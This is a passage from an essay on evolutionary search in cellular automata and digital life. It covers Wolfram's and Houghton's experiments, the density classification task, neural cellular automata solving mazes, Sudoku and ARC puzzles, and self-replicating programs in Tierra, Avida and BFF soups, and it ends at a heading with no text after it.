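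Small changes to the fitness function can also make a search fail. Wolfram tried to evolve three-colour rules that live for exactly 50 steps. Over 100 runs, most got stuck at lifetimes close to 50, even though many three-colour rules live for exactly 50 steps. With four colours there are about 10³⁸ rules, and most runs succeeded.

In the follow-up, Wolfram tried several other goals. When he rewarded width instead of lifetime, the patterns were wider but looked about as complicated as before. When he asked the two-colour rules for a pattern three times as wide as it was high, the search came close but could not reach the one rule he had found that produces it exactly. When he asked for a picture of the letter A, larger rules still gave only poor approximations. Wolfram infers that biological fitness, which he takes to be a coarse goal like width or lifetime, does little to shape the details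 of organisms.

That seems too quick, because although the number of surviving offspring is a single figure, it depends on how well an animal sees, digests, runs, fights infection and does many other things. In the model, only height or width affects the score, so selection can't shape anything else. The model also has no environment or rivals, and it copies programs automatically, whereas other researchers have run populations of programs that have to copy themselves. Wolfram acknowledges these omissions but doubts that they affect the core results. In June 2026 he published *Games between Programs*, an essay on competition.

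### Houghton's populations

Wolfram mostly changed one rule at a time. When he kept populations of up to 50 rules and spliced pairs of them together to imitate sexual reproduction, he saw no substantial difference. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) used the same three-colour rules to study populations more systematically.

Houghton, of the University of Bristol, kept 100 rules in 25 groups of four. In each generation, the program removed the group with the lowest score and replaced it with offspring of the group with the highest. A child took each outcome at random from one of two parents. There was then a 75% chance that the program picked one outcome and chose its colour again at random, which left it unchanged a third of the time. A pattern that repeated itself or was still alive after 3,000 steps scored −1.

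The main comparison was between two ways of scoring a group of four rules. In the "breeding" scheme, a group's score was the sum of its members' lifetimes. In the "cooperation" scheme, it was the lifetime of the best member, so one good rule protected the other three. A third scheme used only mutation, without groups or mixing, and replaced one rule at a time for four times as many generations.

| Scheme | What determines survival | Median lifetime of the best rule |
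|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | The rule's own lifetime | 40 |
| Breeding | Sum of four lifetimes | 48.5 |
| Cooperation | Longest of four lifetimes | 149 |

The medians for breeding and cooperation come from 100 trials of 5,000 generations each. The best rule in the cooperative trials lasted 2,792 steps.

Adding up lifetimes penalizes new discoveries. Four copies of a rule that lives for 52 steps score 208, beating a group with one rule that lives for 149 steps and three that never die, which scores only 146. Under cooperation, the second group wins by 149 to 52. In a typical breeding trial, 97 of the 100 rules ended up with the same lifetime, 52 steps, while in a typical cooperative trial only 29 shared the lifetime of the best rule.

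Houghton connects this to the Baldwin effect, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin's 1896 proposal that learning can guide evolution. An animal that has inherited only part of a useful trait may learn the rest, and so survive long enough for its descendants to inherit the whole. Houghton suggests that cooperation can do the same. If one hen can recognize a snake and another knows how to scare it off, the flock is safe although neither hen could manage alone. The experiment tests only part of this idea, because a group of rules is scored by what its best member achieves alone and can't combine two half-useful abilities. The experiment does support the idea that protecting weaker members keeps a population varied, and that variety helps the search.

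However, none of the three schemes clearly beats picking rules at random. Houghton drew ten million random rules to find out how rare long lifetimes are. About 0.14% lived for more than 40 steps, and roughly one in 21,000 lived for more than 149. The cooperation scheme creates 20,000 new rules in 5,000 generations. Drawing 20,000 rules at random would give about a 62% chance of finding one that lives for more than 149 steps.

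The comparison with random draws is somewhat unfair to the scheme, because many of the offspring are copies of earlier rules and so it tests fewer than 20,000 different ones. Cooperation may also do better over longer runs. In 18 trials of 12,500 generations, the median rose to 276.5. The same number of random draws would typically reach about 240, if long lifetimes keep becoming rarer at the same rate. Houghton set out to compare ways of organizing a population, and that comparison is unaffected. But these results give little reason to think that selection is much better than chance at producing long lifetimes, and the breeding scheme did much worse.

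### Selection for a more specific goal

Selection has a clearer advantage when the goal is specific and the fitness function rewards partial success. In his November 2025 essay *What's Special about Life?*, Wolfram evolved four-colour rules to produce a row of three equal blocks, coloured red, blue and yellow, after 50 steps. The fitness function counted the cells that were wrong. In one run, the search reached the exact row after about 4,000 random changes because it kept each improvement and built on it. Drawing 4,000 rules independently at random, from about 10³⁸ possible rules, would be very unlikely to produce the row.

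The essay is about what Wolfram calls "bulk orchestration", how huge numbers of molecules in a living cell act together to some overall effect. He wanted to know whether evolving for a purpose leaves any general mark on how a system works. He found the evolved patterns tended to contain repeated motifs and partly independent pieces, which he regards as small mechanisms. He measured the patterns' regularity by compressing pictures of them with ordinary file-compression software. Most compressed better than the disorderly patterns of random rules, but not as well as the simplest patterns. During a run, the compressed size typically rose to a peak and then fell, as if the search had to pass through a disorderly stage before it found an orderly solution.

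Some of this order comes from the targets Wolfram chose. A row of three solid blocks is simple, and a disorderly pattern can hardly end in one. When he specified only the colours of the centre column, the cells near the column became orderly while those further out often remained disordered. Other rules met their target for the 50 steps that were scored and then drifted away from it. Selection seems to produce order only in the parts of a pattern that affect the score.

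Adding a requirement can therefore make a pattern simpler. Wolfram asked for rules that produce the four colours in equal numbers, and many of the solutions looked complicated. Changing a single cell usually upset the balance. He then selected for rules that still worked after such disturbances, and the exact solutions that survived were generally simple. This resembles his 2002 claim that selection makes organisms more like engineered systems.

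Another of his experiments helps explain his early failures. He took the row produced by a randomly chosen rule and tried to evolve a rule that would produce the same row. The search usually succeeded if the original pattern looked simple, often by finding a quite different rule. If the pattern looked complicated, many cells were still wrong after 10,000 steps, even though the original rule produces the row exactly. In the 1990s he had been looking for particular kinds of complex behaviour. The searches that have worked since 2024 select for something simple, such as a long life, without specifying the complex behaviour that comes with it.

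Wolfram has given up his general pessimism about step-by-step search. The Wolfram Institute essay describes mutation and selection as very often a dramatic shortcut to rules that do what one wants, and he finds it humbling to have assumed for so many years that adaptive evolution could not be studied with simple, clean experiments. But he still thinks that intricacy comes mainly from computational irreducibility, and that selection merely finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to serve a purpose.

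Wolfram's account is a reasonable explanation of intricacy, and his experiments support it, at least for very short rules. But the same experiments are evidence against it as an explanation of adaptation. To get a row of three blocks, Wolfram had to specify the row, score every attempt and discard the failures. Any fit between these rules and their goals comes from that selection.

The goals are also undemanding because each of these rules always starts from the same single cell, so it has to produce only one pattern. An animal has to respond correctly to varied situations. The nearest equivalent for an automaton is a rule that gives the right answer for many different starting rows.

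## Finding a rule that does a given job

The density task is the usual test of whether a cellular automaton can respond correctly to many starting rows. An odd number of cells, each black or white, form a ring. If most of them start black, the rule must turn the whole ring black, and if most start white, it must turn the whole ring white. An ordinary computer can do this by counting the cells of each colour, but the task is hard for a cellular automaton because the rule updates each cell using only the colours of that cell and its neighbours, and a cell with only two possible colours can't store a running total.

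The obvious rule makes each cell adopt the majority colour in its neighbourhood. With neighbourhoods of seven cells, this soon produces solid patches of black and white. The patches then stop changing, because the neighbourhood of a cell at the edge of a patch contains four cells of its own colour and three of the other. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested this rule on 10,000 random rows in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, and it got none of them right.

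A neighbourhood of seven two-coloured cells has 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Smaller neighbourhoods are easier to search, but the elementary rules do no better than guessing, and 300 searches among five-cell rules never found one with more than 58% accuracy.

### Breeding rules for the task

The researchers used a genetic algorithm:

1. Create 100 random rule tables.
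2. Run each rule on 100 random starting rows of 149 cells, for at most 298 steps. Its score is the fraction of rows that end in the right uniform colour. A row with one wrong cell earns nothing.
3. Keep the 20 best tables unchanged.
4. Make 80 new ones by taking two of the 20, cutting both at the same random point and swapping the ends. Then flip each entry with a probability of 1.6%, or about two entries per table.
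5. Repeat for 100 generations, with new starting rows each time.

The rows used for breeding ranged evenly from all white to all black, so the majority color was easy to detect in many of them. For the final test, the researchers chose each cell's color by a fair coin toss. About two-thirds of such rows contain between 69 and 80 black cells out of 149, which makes the majority hard to detect.

In 11 of the 300 runs, the best rule turned nearly every row the same colour and was right half the time. In 280 runs, the best rule used a trick. One of these rules turns the row black unless it contains a block of at least eight adjacent white cells, in which case it turns the whole row white. Such blocks are more common in rows that are mostly white, so this works better than guessing. But a long enough row nearly always contains one by chance, so the trick fails on very long rows.

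Only nine runs produced rules that compare distant parts of the row. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) takes that low number as clear evidence that good solutions are very hard for a genetic algorithm to find. Other researchers later found better rules with different kinds of evolutionary search. Crutchfield and colleagues give these results for the coin-toss test:

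| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority vote | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spreads white from long runs | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Best rule from the 300 runs | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Genetic programming | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Coevolution | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

Genetic programming used about 2,500 times as much computing as the original search, and its advantage disappears on the longest rows. The coevolution experiment, by Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack, also adjusted the starting rows during the search, favouring those that best separated good rules from bad ones. *Gene Expression Programming* reports that its evolved rules reach about 82.5% and beat every rule written by hand, so the coevolved rule is well ahead of the handwritten ones on rows of 149 cells.

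### How the best rules carry signals

The best-known handmade rule is the work of Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin, who published it in 1978 for a different purpose, the study of reliable computation. Under their rule, a white cell takes the majority colour among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left. A black cell does the same on its right. Where white lies to the left of black, the border stays put. Where black lies to the left of white, a checkerboard grows out of it:

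```
111111000000
111110100000
111101010000
111010101000
```

The checkerboard spreads by one cell per step in each direction, so its two edges act as signals. If a ring has a block of 80 black cells and a block of 69 white ones, the checkerboard replaces all the white and reaches the stationary border after about 69 steps, with 11 black cells left on the other side. Black then advances into the checkerboard from that border at three cells per step, faster than the checkerboard is replacing black at its other end. After about 69 more steps, the whole ring is black. The signal that reaches the border first is the one that crossed the shorter block, so the rule can compare the blocks without any cell counting.

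A random row contains many blocks, and the same contest takes place first between small blocks and then between larger ones. The best rule the genetic algorithm found in the 300 runs works in much the same way as the handmade one, with left and right exchanged, although signals were not part of the score.

Crutchfield and colleagues traced how that rule evolved. The checkerboard first appeared in an ancestor from generation 13, where it made no real difference to the score. By generation 17 the rule depended on it, and when the researchers suppressed it, accuracy on the coin-toss test fell from 59.5% to 54%. In that generation, the border between black and white still drifted to the right at a third of a cell per step, which favored black. One generation later, the border stood still and accuracy rose to 69.1%. The neutral changes in Wolfram's lifetime experiments also supplied features that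 became useful only later.

### Why every rule fails on some rows

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-colour automaton can solve the density task for every starting row, so no search will find a perfect rule.

A perfect rule must turn any mostly white row entirely white, so some mostly white row must lose at least one black cell at the next step. We can make a ring from many copies of that row and a solid stretch of black just long enough to give black a majority of one cell. At the next step, every copy loses a black cell, except perhaps a few at the ends, and the solid stretch stays black apart from a few cells near its edges. With enough copies, the losses outweigh any effects at the edges, so black loses its majority. A perfect rule would then have to turn the new row white, but the row it came from was mostly black and should turn black.

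The proof assumes a single rule throughout and a uniform final row. Fukś (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, showed that Rule 184 followed by Rule 232 gives the right answer every time. Rule 184 treats black cells as cars on a one-way road, each moving one place to the right if that place is free. After about half as many steps as there are cells, the cars are spread so evenly that only the majority colour still has two cells side by side. Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, then spreads that colour round the ring. But something has to switch the rules at the right moment, which depends on the length of the row.

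Rule 184 never changes the number of black cells. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) proved in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* that any automaton that classifies density must have this property. Rule 184 can classify density by itself if an observer accepts a different form of answer, in which the majority colour is the one that still has adjacent cells. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the form of answer the researchers required.

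### The "edge of chaos"

The first attempt to evolve rules for this task was meant to test a general theory about which rules can do useful computation. Christopher Langton had proposed sorting rules by a number he called λ (lambda), which for two-colour rules is the fraction of black outcomes in the table. If λ is near zero, almost everything turns white. As λ rises towards one half, the typical behaviour becomes repetitive, then complicated, then apparently random, so Wolfram's classes appear in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Langton argued that a computer must both store and move information, and that rules near the transition from order to randomness are the most likely to do both.

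Norman Packard tested this by breeding seven-cell rules for the density task. After 100 generations, his rules had gathered around λ values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to where he had located the two transitions. There are two because exchanging black and white turns λ into 1 − λ. He concluded that evolution tends to favour rules at the edge of chaos when it selects for complex computation.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment, but in 30 runs their rules gathered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's values. They explained that this is to be expected because the task treats the two colours alike, so a rule that produces far more of one colour than the other will sometimes destroy a majority. The handmade rule has a λ of exactly one half, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range, yet it does not behave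 chaotically. Most rule tables have a λ near one half, and when the researchers switched selection off, random mutation and mixing moved the population towards one half.

The two peaks on either side of one half came from rules that spread long runs of one colour. Rules that spread black do better if they otherwise produce mostly white, and rules that spread white do better if they otherwise produce mostly black. The best evolved rule got about 95% of evenly spread starting rows right, compared with 98% for the handmade rule.

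Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's result differed from theirs. They had to guess some of his settings, and adding a mechanism like the one he used to keep the population varied didn't change their result. Their experiment removes Packard's evidence for Langton's idea but doesn't refute the idea in general, because the density task largely determines the λ of a good rule and so isn't a suitable test.

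λ is also a crude measure. Rule 15, which only shifts a row and reverses its colours, has the same λ as Rule 30, though Langton apparently never meant it to predict the behaviour of such small rules. Nor does a disorderly appearance mean that a rule has no structure. Rule 18 looks random, but in most of its pattern every second cell is white. Once that background has been filtered out, what remains is a set of wandering defects that cancel when they meet. Meanwhile the rules that solve the density task best belong in class 1, since they turn nearly every row into a uniform one. Wolfram's classes describe what the pictures look like, which turns out to be a poor guide to which rules are useful.

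### Training a rule by gradient descent

Each test in a genetic algorithm shows how well a rule did, but not which of the 128 entries to change. An entry can only be flipped, not adjusted gradually, so the algorithm has to find improvements by trial and error.

A neural cellular automaton replaces the table with a small neural network, and each cell holds a list of numbers instead of a colour. The network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which can be adjusted by tiny amounts. After a single run, one can measure the error and work backwards through every step to calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected it. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process.

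In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues used this method to grow a picture, such as a small lizard, from a single cell. Each cell held 16 numbers. Four set its colour and opacity, and the other 12 had no assigned meaning but could be used by the cells to signal to each other. The same network of about 8,000 weights updated every cell from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Each training run lasted 64 to 96 steps, after which the researchers compared the grid with the target picture.

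The first networks grew the right picture, but in many of them it then spread or dissolved, because nothing after the last training step affected the error. The researchers fixed this by saving finished grids and using them as new starting points, so that the network also had to preserve the picture. They erased parts of some saved grids during training, which taught the network to grow the missing parts back.

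### Mazes, Sudoku and ARC puzzles

In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues at Google applied the same training method to reasoning problems. These systems are less strict than the automata described so far because only a random selection of cells updates at each step, but each cell still gets information only from its immediate neighbours.

Their maze solver has about 10,000 weights. They trained it for three minutes on 9 × 9 mazes, and it solved all 1,000 test mazes measuring 201 × 201, in up to 13,000 steps. A larger network from earlier work, with 784,000 weights, solved 74% of them. Activity spreads along all the paths at once, then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase them. For mazes without loops, a person could write a local rule that turns any open cell with walls on three sides into a wall, unless it is the start or the finish.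 That makes the result less surprising, but the network wasn't given this rule, and the method it learned still worked on grids about 500 times larger than the ones it trained on.

Sudoku is a harder test of local rules, since a digit in one corner can rule out a digit in another. The researchers trained an automaton on puzzles with at least 31 digits filled in and tested it on harder ones with as few as 17. It solved 66.1% of them in a single attempt. It solved 98.5% when given 2,048 attempts per puzzle, each from a different random start, with the most confident answer selected automatically. On a set of extremely difficult puzzles, a different automaton solved 92.7% with 512 attempts, while the best competing network, whose cells are not limited to information from their neighbours, solved 98.8% with 100 attempts.

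The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) comes closest to testing general ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A puzzle might require filling in enclosed areas or continuing a pattern. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the direct approach, which is to learn an update rule from a puzzle's examples and run it on the test grid. *ARC-NCA* (2025) also used a separate network for each puzzle and solved 12.9% of 262 selected puzzles, according to Etcheverry and colleagues.

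Etcheverry and colleagues raised this to 48.8% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC's first version, with two guesses per puzzle and a network of 3.5 million weights. They first trained one network on many puzzles. For each new puzzle, they made 51 versions of its examples by turning, reflecting and recolouring them, and trained the network further on those. They then ran it 3,264 times on the test grid and submitted the two most common answers. A network of similar size with long-range connections scored 60.1%. The researchers wanted to find out whether cells that communicate only with their neighbours can solve such puzzles at all, not to set a record, and they found that such cells can solve about half of them.

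In all these systems, almost all the information about how to solve the problem is in the rule, whereas in Cook's Rule 110 computer the task-specific part had to go into the starting row. The starting grid in these systems contains only the problem, apart from some random noise and, for ARC, a learned code for the puzzle.

### Where the information comes from

In August 2024 Wolfram published an essay on minimal models of machine learning. In one model, each cell can follow either of two simple automaton rules at each step. Training chooses the rule for every position in the grid, using the same kind of step-by-step search as his lifetime experiments. Trained grids can compute simple functions, though their patterns usually show no mechanism that a person would recognize. Wolfram concludes that training finds behaviour that simple programs already produce and that happens to fit the task,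 rather than constructing a solution piece by piece. He compares this to building a wall from rocks of whatever shape one finds, instead of from bricks.

The history of the density rule partly supports him, since the checkerboard existed before selection favored it. Crutchfield and colleagues likewise describe the genetic algorithm as exploiting patterns that automata form naturally. But people can understand how their best rule works. Their simplified model left out the cells and tracked only the signals, their speeds and the results of their collisions. It predicted that the rule would be right 77.5% of the time, exactly the rate they had measured. For five of the rule's ancestors, the predictions were at most 5.6 percentage points off. The maze solver's method is also easy to follow. A search can therefore find solutions as orderly as an engineer's, at least when the task is simple enough.

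Any search also starts with the solution already among the candidates. Picking one table out of the 2¹²⁸ takes 128 bits, which the experimenters never supplied directly, although they did supply starting rows, a definition of the right answer and a procedure for changing tables. A program containing all of this would be longer than the table it produces, so the search creates no information in the algorithmic sense. It contributes computation. A single run of the genetic algorithm tests up to 10,000 tables on 100 rows each, which can take some 44 billion cell updates.

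The score matters most, and in several of these experiments it came from a program that could already do the job. The computer counted the black cells to mark a density rule right or wrong. The maze and Sudoku automata learned from problems that came with solutions. Training turned a known method, or its results, into a rule that works without central control, which is useful but doesn't discover a new ability. ARC is different because no known procedure solves every puzzle. People invented the puzzles and drew the examples, and a programmer wrote generators that produce more examples for the training puzzles. The network has to use these to find a method that nobody has written down for it, and it fails on about half of the evaluation puzzles.

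## Whether complexity keeps rising in a system left to run

A search that rewards programs for doing one job has nothing left to select for once a program does it perfectly. Evolution on Earth has had no such endpoint, and new kinds of organism have kept appearing for more than three billion years. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies living systems by building them in computers, call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new adaptive structures, with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity.

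Kurzweil claims that cellular automata and genetic algorithms level off in complexity, meaning that neither is open-ended. Nobody has yet refuted him by building a system that clearly is. Several systems have produced abilities that no one programmed, including self-copying from a random start, but each has either run into a limit or relied on something its experimenters supplied.

### What would count as open-ended

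Novelty alone is too easy a test, since a counter displays a new number at every step and nobody would call it creative. The new structures have to differ in a way that matters, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. *TerraLingua* (2026), which concerns communities of language-model agents, explains that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody foresaw. A biologist who had decided to track body size would have missed the appearance of language. Some existing measures make sense only for a single piece of software, and *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an argument that open-endedness can't be quantified at all.

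No finite run can show that a system's complexity will keep rising forever, and a long plateau doesn't show that it has stopped rising, since Wolfram's evolving automata often stayed on a plateau for a long time before a sudden jump. A computer with finite memory has only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop producing anything new. The practical question is whether new kinds of structure keep appearing for as long as anyone can run the system.

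### Replicators built by hand

Evolution needs things that make copies of themselves, and copying by itself is cheap. Under Rule 90, where each cell's colour after 2ⁿ steps depends on just two starting cells, any pattern that is narrow enough turns into two complete copies of itself. With 1101, this takes two steps:

```
  1101
 111001
11011101
```

Rule 90 copies every pattern equally well, so selection cannot favor one over another. In von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, the pattern itself carries out the copying. It contains a construction machine and a tape of instructions. The machine follows the instructions to build a second machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. A change to the tape therefore alters the offspring and passes to later generations, as evolution requires.

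Langton, who devised the λ measure, showed in 1984 that much smaller loops could reproduce, and enthusiasts have since designed self-copying patterns in Conway's Game of Life. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that von Neumann and Langton were engineering individual replicators. They proved that simple rules allow self-replication, but a person had to work out the arrangement of cells. *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later automaton, Evoloop, in which self-copying loops compete for space and begin to evolve.

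### Tierra and Avida

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, the replicators are computer programs. Ray wrote one program that copied itself and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time while random errors altered them. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the descendants diversified into forms that included parasites and symbionts. Ray had not rewarded parasitism, but it succeeded because the memory was full of other programs to exploit. Each new type of program therefore changed the conditions for the rest. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) call the results interesting but limited, although one might hope that such feedback would keep evolution going.

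Avida, a later system, also rewards programs for solving problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how a complex ability evolves. They began each population with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. A program gained extra running time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers.

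The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. The reward for a function doubled with each NAND it needed, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the bits of two numbers match, and needs at least five NANDs. The factors multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as an equally long program that performed none.

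| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they went through more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. No particular simpler function was essential, but some had to be rewarded.

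The researchers could trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent, and 18 of those changes were harmful. The change just before EQU disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, EQU disappeared. Of the 60 instructions in the first program that performed EQU, 35 were necessary for it, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

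Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding intermediate steps. They reply that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features arise in exactly this way. That is a good answer for the origin of EQU, but it doesn't show that complexity can keep rising, because the experiment rewarded only nine functions. In the population they traced, programs in the winning lineage performed all nine from the 306th change onwards. After that, no new function would be rewarded, and selection could only favour programs that copied themselves more efficiently or withstood errors better.

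### Self-copiers from random programs

Tierra and Avida both begin with an ancestor that someone wrote. *Computational Life* asked whether self-copying programs would appear without one. The main experiment uses BFF, a language with only ten instructions. They move two markers along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one marker to the other, and repeat a section in a loop. Most of the 256 possible bytes do nothing. The procedure is:

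1. Fill a "soup" with 2¹⁷, or 131,072, programs of 64 random bytes each.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
3. Run the result as a single program of 128 bytes, stopping it after at most 8,192 steps. The program's instructions and data share the same tape, so it can overwrite any part of itself.
4. Cut the tape in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Keep pairing programs in this way, while occasionally changing a byte at random.

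Nobody scores the programs. For a long time they only scramble each other, but then one may appear that copies itself over whatever program it is joined to. Both copies can then convert other programs, and their descendants soon fill the soup. In one run, the researchers traced the first self-copier to epoch 2,354, where an epoch is one round of pairings. It couldn't tolerate bytes with the value zero, and after a period of "zero-poisoning" a new family of self-copiers took over the soup. Another self-copier's loop copied it backwards, but the copy was identical because the program was a palindrome.

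To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the soup. They calculated the bits per byte expected from byte frequencies alone, then subtracted the bits per byte left after compression. This score is about zero for random bytes and high for many copies of one program. They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

| Version | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| 16,000 epochs, with mutation | 40% |
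| 16,000 epochs, no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | about 50% |
| 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| 128 epochs, with one handwritten self-copier added | 22% |

The short runs show that a random soup seldom starts with a self-copier, since one present at the start would have had about a one in five chance of taking over. The runs without mutation show that self-copiers can arise without random changes from outside. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

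The choice of language matters. SUBLEQ has just one instruction and can carry out any computation, yet its soups stayed random through billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They also devised a variant in which a self-copier needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared there either. When they added a self-copier by hand, it often took over. Self-copiers are possible in any language that can carry out every computation, but that doesn't make them likely to appear.

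### Whether the soup is a good searcher

Two years later, a team that again included Blaise Agüera y Arcas weakened the original conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognizes a self-copier directly, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. They then compared running the soup with drawing programs at random.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
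|---|---|
| The soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last method needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. The byte 64 helps because it can set the two markers exactly one program's length apart, ready for copying. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs isn't an unusually powerful way to search.

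The comparison slightly favors random methods, because the best of them use what people know about BFF. Without that knowledge, random drawing is about six times slower than the soup. Changing only 1% of the bytes at a time, with every new value equally likely, takes 440 million programs, 88 times as many as the soup. Interaction seems to find a better mixture of bytes by itself, but a person can find a much better one in a few minutes of thought. Either way, the soup is still necessary for a self-copier to spread.

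Agüera y Arcas has also argued that intelligence grows by merger, as replicators combine into larger ones that can do more. Biology has precedents, such as the energy-producing parts of our cells, which descend from free-living bacteria. In BFF, Knierim and colleagues define a merger as a program copying two or more neighbouring bytes that have never been copied together before. They cancelled any merger that built on too many earlier ones or combined too many separate pieces. Self-copiers still appeared, and even strict limits delayed them only somewhat, so they don't have to be assembled from smaller replicators.

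The limits on merging did stop self-copiers from taking over, but this is weak evidence that merging matters, because a new self-copier's first full copy can itself count as a merger and the limits may block it. The team still believes that living things make powerful use of recombined genes, but doesn't consider BFF an effective model of this. Merging also need not lead to intelligence. A soup without tasks favours whatever copies itself most reliably, so selection would make merged replicators cleverer only if cleverness helped them copy.

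### After the takeover

The original experiments showed some signs that change continues. When the researchers used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first self-copiers wrote themselves into their partners two bytes at a time. Several variants usually coexisted until sturdier programs, which used a built-in instruction for copying whole blocks of memory, replaced them all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for more complex dynamics anecdotal. Their compression score can show that something has taken over, but not whether the programs later become more sophisticated, because a soup of identical copies of any random string would also score high.

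Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the Z80 programs a task besides copying themselves. They placed 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes on 32 separate grids and assigned each grid a polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, so the harder polynomials require loops. Giving the right answer for three inputs raised a program's probability of meeting another program from 0.3 to as much as 1. Programs still had to copy themselves, because the system never copied them.

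Both abilities evolved, but at first they interfered with each other. The early self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Block-copying programs then took over. They needed only a few bytes to reproduce, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Block-copying programs also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. When the experiment also penalized long calculations, programs evolved that could distinguish a test from a meeting with another program and took fewer steps during the test.

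Populations that worked in isolation on one hard polynomial consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations succeeded when 5% of meetings could be with a program from any grid, which let solutions to easy tasks spread and serve as starting points for harder ones. This agrees with the result for EQU in Avida. In both experiments, people supplied the problems, including some easy ones. Once programs have solved them all, selection can still favour programs that use fewer steps or copy themselves more reliably, but there are no new problems for them to solve.

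*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) makes running, interacting and copying draw on one limited supply of energy. Self-copying programs that don't destroy their partners evolve and persist under this limit, including when programs have to earn energy by solving tasks together. The experimenters again added the energy limit and the tasks, and stable cooperation is not the same as continually producing new behaviour.

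### Letting a neural network judge novelty

Some researchers have used large trained networks to recognize interesting behaviour, instead of choosing the problems themselves. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. They compared each frame of a simulation with the most similar earlier frame and gave a high score if the two looked different.

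They applied this to every automaton of the Game of Life's type. Each rule sets whether a cell will be live or dead in 18 cases, since the cell can start live or dead and have zero to eight live neighbours, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rules. The Game of Life scored in the top 5%, or about 13,000 rules. The highest-scoring automata neither froze nor exploded. But a high score over a limited run doesn't show that novelty lasts. The researchers didn't try this search on Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, because early tests suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there.

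Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, tried to keep Lenia evolving by supplying new goals. A second network, Gemma-3, took a video of the simulation as input and generated a text description of the next target, and a search then adjusted Lenia to match it. They did this eight times from each of nine starting prompts, such as "a caterpillar".

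When Lenia had to match only the newest target, the novelty score within a simulation rose by an average of 0.009 between the first round and the last, from typical values around 0.05. The score fell for two of the nine prompts, and the average rise was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Lenia had to match the whole sequence of targets, the average change was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. Some simulations died out. In one of these, which started from "a flower", Gemma-3 also ran out of new targets, repeating the word "fragment" in its last four proposals.

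### Programs that evolve against each other

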